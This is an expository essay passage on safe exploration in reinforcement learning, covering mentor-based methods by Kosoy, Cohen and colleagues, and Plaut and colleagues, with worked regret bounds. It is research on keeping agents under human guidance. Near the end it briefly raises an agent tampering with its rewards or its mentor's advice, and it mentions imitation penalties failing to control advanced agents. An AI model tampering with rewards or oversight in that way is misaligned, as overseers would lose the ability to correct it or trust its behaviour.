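The rows for 3 and 5 matter because most of these experiments consist of a few training runs. Each run contains many episodes, but they are not independent because they share data, networks and often errors, such as an error in the run's ensemble. When estimating the chance that a new training run will have a violation, the five clean runs with SOOPER therefore count as five trials, and they cannot rule out a violation rate of nearly half.

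Exploration also breaks the assumption that p stays the same. The agent keeps changing its policy and entering new states, so 1,000 safe trips on flat ground are weak evidence about its first trip along a ledge. More trials of the same kind would not fix this. Knowing how close the agent came to the limit helps more, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports the highest cost during training for each simulated task. A run whose cost peaked at 24 with a budget of 25 came close to a violation, which a count of zero violations would not show.

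## Letting a mentor take the risk out of exploration

An agent that reaches an unfamiliar slope may not have to try it, because someone else may already know whether it is safe. A *mentor* is a person or trusted system that chooses an action for the agent or shows it one, much as a driving instructor teaches learners about braking on ice before they skid.

An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking a mentor one question. But an agent that asks at every step never becomes independent, and it takes up all of the mentor's time. Work on mentors therefore aims for an agent that eventually does roughly as well as the mentor or better, while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero.

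### A mentor who only has to be sane

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for an agent that may face traps and never gets a reset. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor's action takes effect in the real environment, and the agent sees both the action and the result. The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

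1. It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run. This rules out entering traps but allows ordinary mistakes, such as a detour.
2. It takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some fixed number p.

A mentor who picks at random among ten safe actions, one of which is the best, qualifies for any p below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would be safe but would keep earning a mediocre reward, so it has to learn to do better than the mentor. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's earlier work made the stricter assumption that the best action was the mentor's most likely choice.

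The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds and how the mentor behaves, and one of them must be true. The agent then works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action counts as safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
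3. It updates the probabilities from what it sees and drops any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.
4. After a fixed number of steps, it draws a new hypothesis.

Suppose that under the drawn hypothesis the best route leads down a ramp, while under another the ramp ends in a trap. The agent delegates at the top. If the mentor drives down, that rules out the second hypothesis, since a sane mentor would never enter a trap. If p is 0.1 and the mentor has turned away 50 times, the probability of that record under the first hypothesis is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the agent will soon drop it. In both cases the agent finds out without taking the ramp on its own initiative. Dropping hypotheses does carry a small risk, because an unlikely one may be true.

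Let H be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps it plans for. The regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, is at most of order H^(−1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is at most of order H^(1/4). If the horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on the regret falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the bound on delegations rises only tenfold.

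The constants are much less encouraging. The regret bound also contains the factor

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (c + 1))^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and c is the reward that an ordinary, recoverable mistake can cost. With ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and c = 9, this factor is about 134. Even if we set a further, unspecified constant to 1, the bound drops below 1% only for horizons longer than about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. The agent also has to know its horizon in advance, and the proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

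### Deferring when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proposed their own agent, Mentee, in the same paper as the Try Everything lemma. Mentee is a Bayesian agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and to a range of policies the mentor might have, and it does not need a finite list of states or hypotheses. At each step, it either defers to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

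The chance of deferring depends on the *expected information gain*, which measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to shift if the mentor takes over for a while. The gain is zero if the agent can already predict what the mentor will do and what will follow. For a lever that pays 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, the gain from one more pull falls roughly like 1/n after n pulls. The full rule is

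P(defer) = Σₘ Σₖ min(1, ηVₘₖ / m) / (m²(m + 1))

Here m is the length of a possible stretch of mentoring (1, 2, 3 and so on), k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant the designer chooses. Vₘₖ is the gain the agent expected, k steps ago, from the m steps that followed. For example, if η is 0.1 and one step of mentoring should yield 2 units of information, the term for m = 1 adds 0.1 to the chance of deferring. Looking back k steps keeps the chance from dropping sharply partway through a useful stretch. The weights add up to 1, so an agent with an enormous amount to learn from stretches of every length would always defer.

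Cohen and colleagues prove two limit results. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have some prior probability, and that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. Then, with probability 1:

- The chance of deferring goes to zero.
- The value of Mentee's policy, from wherever it now is, eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy from the same position, up to a gap that shrinks to zero.

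The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If the chance of deferring kept returning above some fixed level, the agent would gain a fixed amount of information each time, and the total would grow without limit. The second follows because an agent with almost nothing left to learn from the mentor can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do. It can also predict the results of its own policy, so it would switch if its own were worse.

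The Try Everything lemma does not apply to Mentee, which only has to match its mentor. If the mentor never drives over a ledge, Mentee need not find out whether the fourth drive leads to Heaven.

But the second result has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. It still holds if Mentee drives into a crater while following its own beliefs, because the mentor could do no better from the bottom. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the agent's exploration is safe. They say they do not guarantee its overall safety, and warn that it could generalize badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Neither result specifies how long the agent takes to get there.

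In the ten-by-ten grid of traps described earlier, the trap-avoiding guide served as Mentee's mentor. Mentee earned more reward than the guide and the three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred on 6.7% of the steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The chance of deferring fell slowly, and whenever the guide wandered away from a reward dispenser, Mentee took a while to get back. The test favored Mentee because this mentor was much easier to model than a human would be. Mentee knew in advance that the mentor picks evenly among some set of directions in each square.

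### Why an agent that rarely asks is usually doomed

Bayesian inference over many possible environments takes a lot of computation, and a rover may never see exactly the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024, revised 2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell replaced this inference with a measure of distance between states.

In this model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Total regret has to go to zero, because a vanishing average risk per step can still leave a large chance of catastrophe. For example, the chance of survival is about 37% with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step over 1,000 steps, and still about 37% with a risk of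 1 in a million over a million steps. The agent never observes the risks and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

The central assumption is *local generalization*. If μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's action in s, then

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

for all states s and s′. In other words, advice given in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Suppose a mentor tells a rover to drive straight up a 10° slope, and L is 0.01 per degree. Doing the same on a 12° slope is then at most 2 percentage points riskier than doing what the mentor would advise there. If the mentor always makes the best choice, the assumption follows from a Lipschitz bound on μ.

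Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If an agent asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, there are worst cases in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is nearly certain not to survive where the mentor certainly would.

The proof uses two actions and states drawn at random between 0 and 1. It divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because the risk vanishes at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking the assumption, and asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about another.

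For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 times. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it must guess there and will be wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong steps with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

### When asking rarely is enough

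The worst case requires a mentor whose policy could be any pattern. Most sensible policies are simpler. Suppose the agent knows that its mentor drives up every slope below some angle and turns back from every steeper one. Once it has seen the mentor drive up a 20° slope, it knows the mentor would drive up any gentler one. The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of states for which the class includes every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for these slope policies, but grows without limit for the patterns in the proof.

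Plaut and colleagues show that the agent's regret and its rate of asking for help both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension and the states are spread out enough that they don't keep landing on the hardest cases. If an adversary can choose the states freely, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that limits the number of mistakes a learner makes even then.

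The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and uses the weights to propose an action. The agent then looks for the nearest state where it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then so that the weights keep improving.

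The weights keep mistakes rare. A mistake here means choosing a different action from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the harm by requiring that the mentor has approved the chosen action in a similar state. With n-dimensional states, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. For n = 2 and a million steps, these are about 6% and 250,000 if we also ignore constants.

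The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because it is easy to match a mentor who eventually causes a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to go ahead if no such mentor exists.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2024 paper left open whether an agent can earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets while asking for help less and less often. In February 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, the first version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor earns in a separate run, so the agent's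 loss from falling into a trap counts in full.

The proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a harder problem into an easier one. As an example for all three, suppose there are a million steps, L = 1, and the learner would make at most 5 mistakes if it saw the mentor's action after every step.

The agent asks the mentor on a random tenth of the steps, about 100,000 in all, and trains the learner on only those steps. Its expected number of mistakes over the whole run is then at most ten times as high, or 50.

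**Checking for familiarity.** The agent adds the distance check, with a limit of 0.001. Each mistake now adds at most L × 0.001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. But the agent has to ask the mentor whenever it meets an unfamiliar state. In one dimension, covering a range of length 1 takes on the order of 1,000 questions. In two dimensions, covering a square takes on the order of a million, as many as there are steps.

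**Moving to an MDP.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It splits the regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent visits. The agent never observes risks or rewards, so it would behave the same way however catastrophe were defined. Catastrophe can therefore be defined afterward, in the proof, as the agent missing good states that the mentor would have reached. The extra probability of this is at most 0.05 at any step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first part of the regret is at most 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000. The second part is at most 1 per mistake, or 50. Altogether the agent loses at most about 5% of the highest possible reward.

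This works only for an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every problem of this type. A rover that stays safe in one MDP by never moving isn't guaranteed to stay safe in others. Local generalization must also hold for the transitions, so that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states with similar probabilities.

### What the exponent means

With the distance limit and the rate of asking chosen to balance each other, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

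T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T gives the loss and the share of questions per step, which shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 5/6, or 0.83 | 21/22, or 0.95 |
| Bound per step after a million steps | 10% | 53% |
| Steps until the bound is 10% | 1 million | 10²² |
| Extra time needed to halve the bound | 64 times as long | 4.2 million times as long |

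In two dimensions, such as a rover's position, the agent becomes noticeably more independent over a long run. In ten dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in a camera image, it never does in practice, because 10²² steps would take more than 300 billion years at a thousand steps per second.

The exponent is so high because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, not because of the danger. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko reached the same exponent for regret in 2012 while assuming that every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because building a suitable list of candidate policies takes too much computation.

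Their agent learns only to match its mentor. Kosoy's agent and Mentee also learn from the environment, so Kosoy's can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, and Mentee may outperform its mentor.

### A mentor who does not recognize the danger

Instead of providing actions when asked, the mentor could watch the agent and block any dangerous action it is about to take. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is better if the mentor can be trusted to recognize risky actions as they arise, since it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they doubt that a mentor always can. In a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, then fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it. Similarly, a hiker can stay safe from avalanches by keeping to the marked path without knowing which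 slopes would slide.

This is a good reason to have the mentor act and not just veto. Having the mentor act doesn't help once the agent acts for itself, and the three methods differ in what the agent does then. Mentee might work out an unfamiliar sequence and try it. Kosoy's agent would delegate unless the mentor might take the action under every remaining hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask for help in any state far from those where it has already asked.

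None of the three guarantees protects the agent if the mentor's own habits have become dangerous. Suppose a mentor has driven across a frozen lake every winter and does so again after an unusually warm week. Kosoy's first condition then fails, so the theorem no longer applies. The other two guarantees still hold, but they only ensure that the agent does about as well as a mentor who falls through the ice. A mentor may also act sensibly when working alone but much less so when it has to take over halfway through a plan it did not make and does not understand.

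Kosoy has weakened the condition for cases where the danger is already present and the mentor cannot remove it alone. If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay loses some long-term value, so a "sane" mentor would already have to be taking the best possible countermeasures. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* allows the mentor to lose a little value in dangerous states, as long as it is sane once the danger has passed.

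In the essay's example, a disaster can be averted only by entering the right code of n binary digits. The mentor types at random, but it will sometimes confirm the right code when it sees it, and hardly ever a wrong one. With 30 digits there are about a billion codes, so the mentor alone would almost certainly be too late. An agent with a short list of candidates can type one in and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it, so the mentor has to recognize a good plan but doesn't have to find it. As the codes get longer, and the risk per step falls at a suitable rate, the probability of disaster goes to one for the mentor alone and to zero for the agent.

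The agent might also interfere with the mentor's advice. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a result that Kosoy left out of the 2019 paper for lack of space. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the agent never tampers with its rewards or the advice. The announcement adds that these models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

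### Situations that look alike but are not

In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But suppose the risk jumps above 3 mm. If the agent measures distance in millimeters, with a limit of 0.2, and the mentor has said that the 3 mm spot needs no treatment, the agent may treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar and send the patient home.

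They reply that the fault lies in how the state is described. A better description would place the two spots far apart, and local generalization would hold again. The agent only has to know how far the present case is from the nearest relevant one, not the description itself or the value of L.

Whoever supplies the distances still has to do the hardest part. A measure that put these two spots far apart would already reflect the medical fact that the agent was supposed to learn. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem. They also prove that without their assumption of local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy belongs to a simple class and the states are well spread out, because a single mistake could then be fatal.

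Kosoy's agent and Mentee do not measure distances, but they depend on their hypotheses in much the same way. If every hypothesis on Kosoy's list treats the two spots as the same state, the agent will never delegate at the second.

### A mentor who is slow or expensive

All three models assume that help arrives before the agent has to act. This suits a rover, which can stand still for the 16.6 minutes of radio delay. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 meters while its mentor thinks for two seconds, so it would need something safe to do in the meantime, which none of the three theorems provides.

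The number of questions is also a problem. For two-dimensional states and a million steps, the 2025 bound allows about 100,000 questions. Answering them at ten seconds each would take a mentor about 278 hours. One alternative to asking is to train a model to imitate the mentor and penalize the agent for straying from it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the imitation is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do.

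*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor, because giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical. In each case, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward has no lower limit and can fall further with distance from familiar cases. The agent follows the policy only within a trusted region around those cases, and only where its data do not already show that doing so is harmful. If the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero, though again very slowly in high dimensions.

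The caution is needed because an agent that always acts on its first case can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar cases are common enough. But caution doesn't help when every case is far from anything familiar, because then no strategy works. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all at distance 1,000, and L is 1. Acting might bring a reward of 1 each time, or it might lose 999 at the first attempt. An agent that never acts may give up a total of 1,000, and one that acts even once may lose almost as much. Without a mentor, the agent can't tell in advance which situation it is in.
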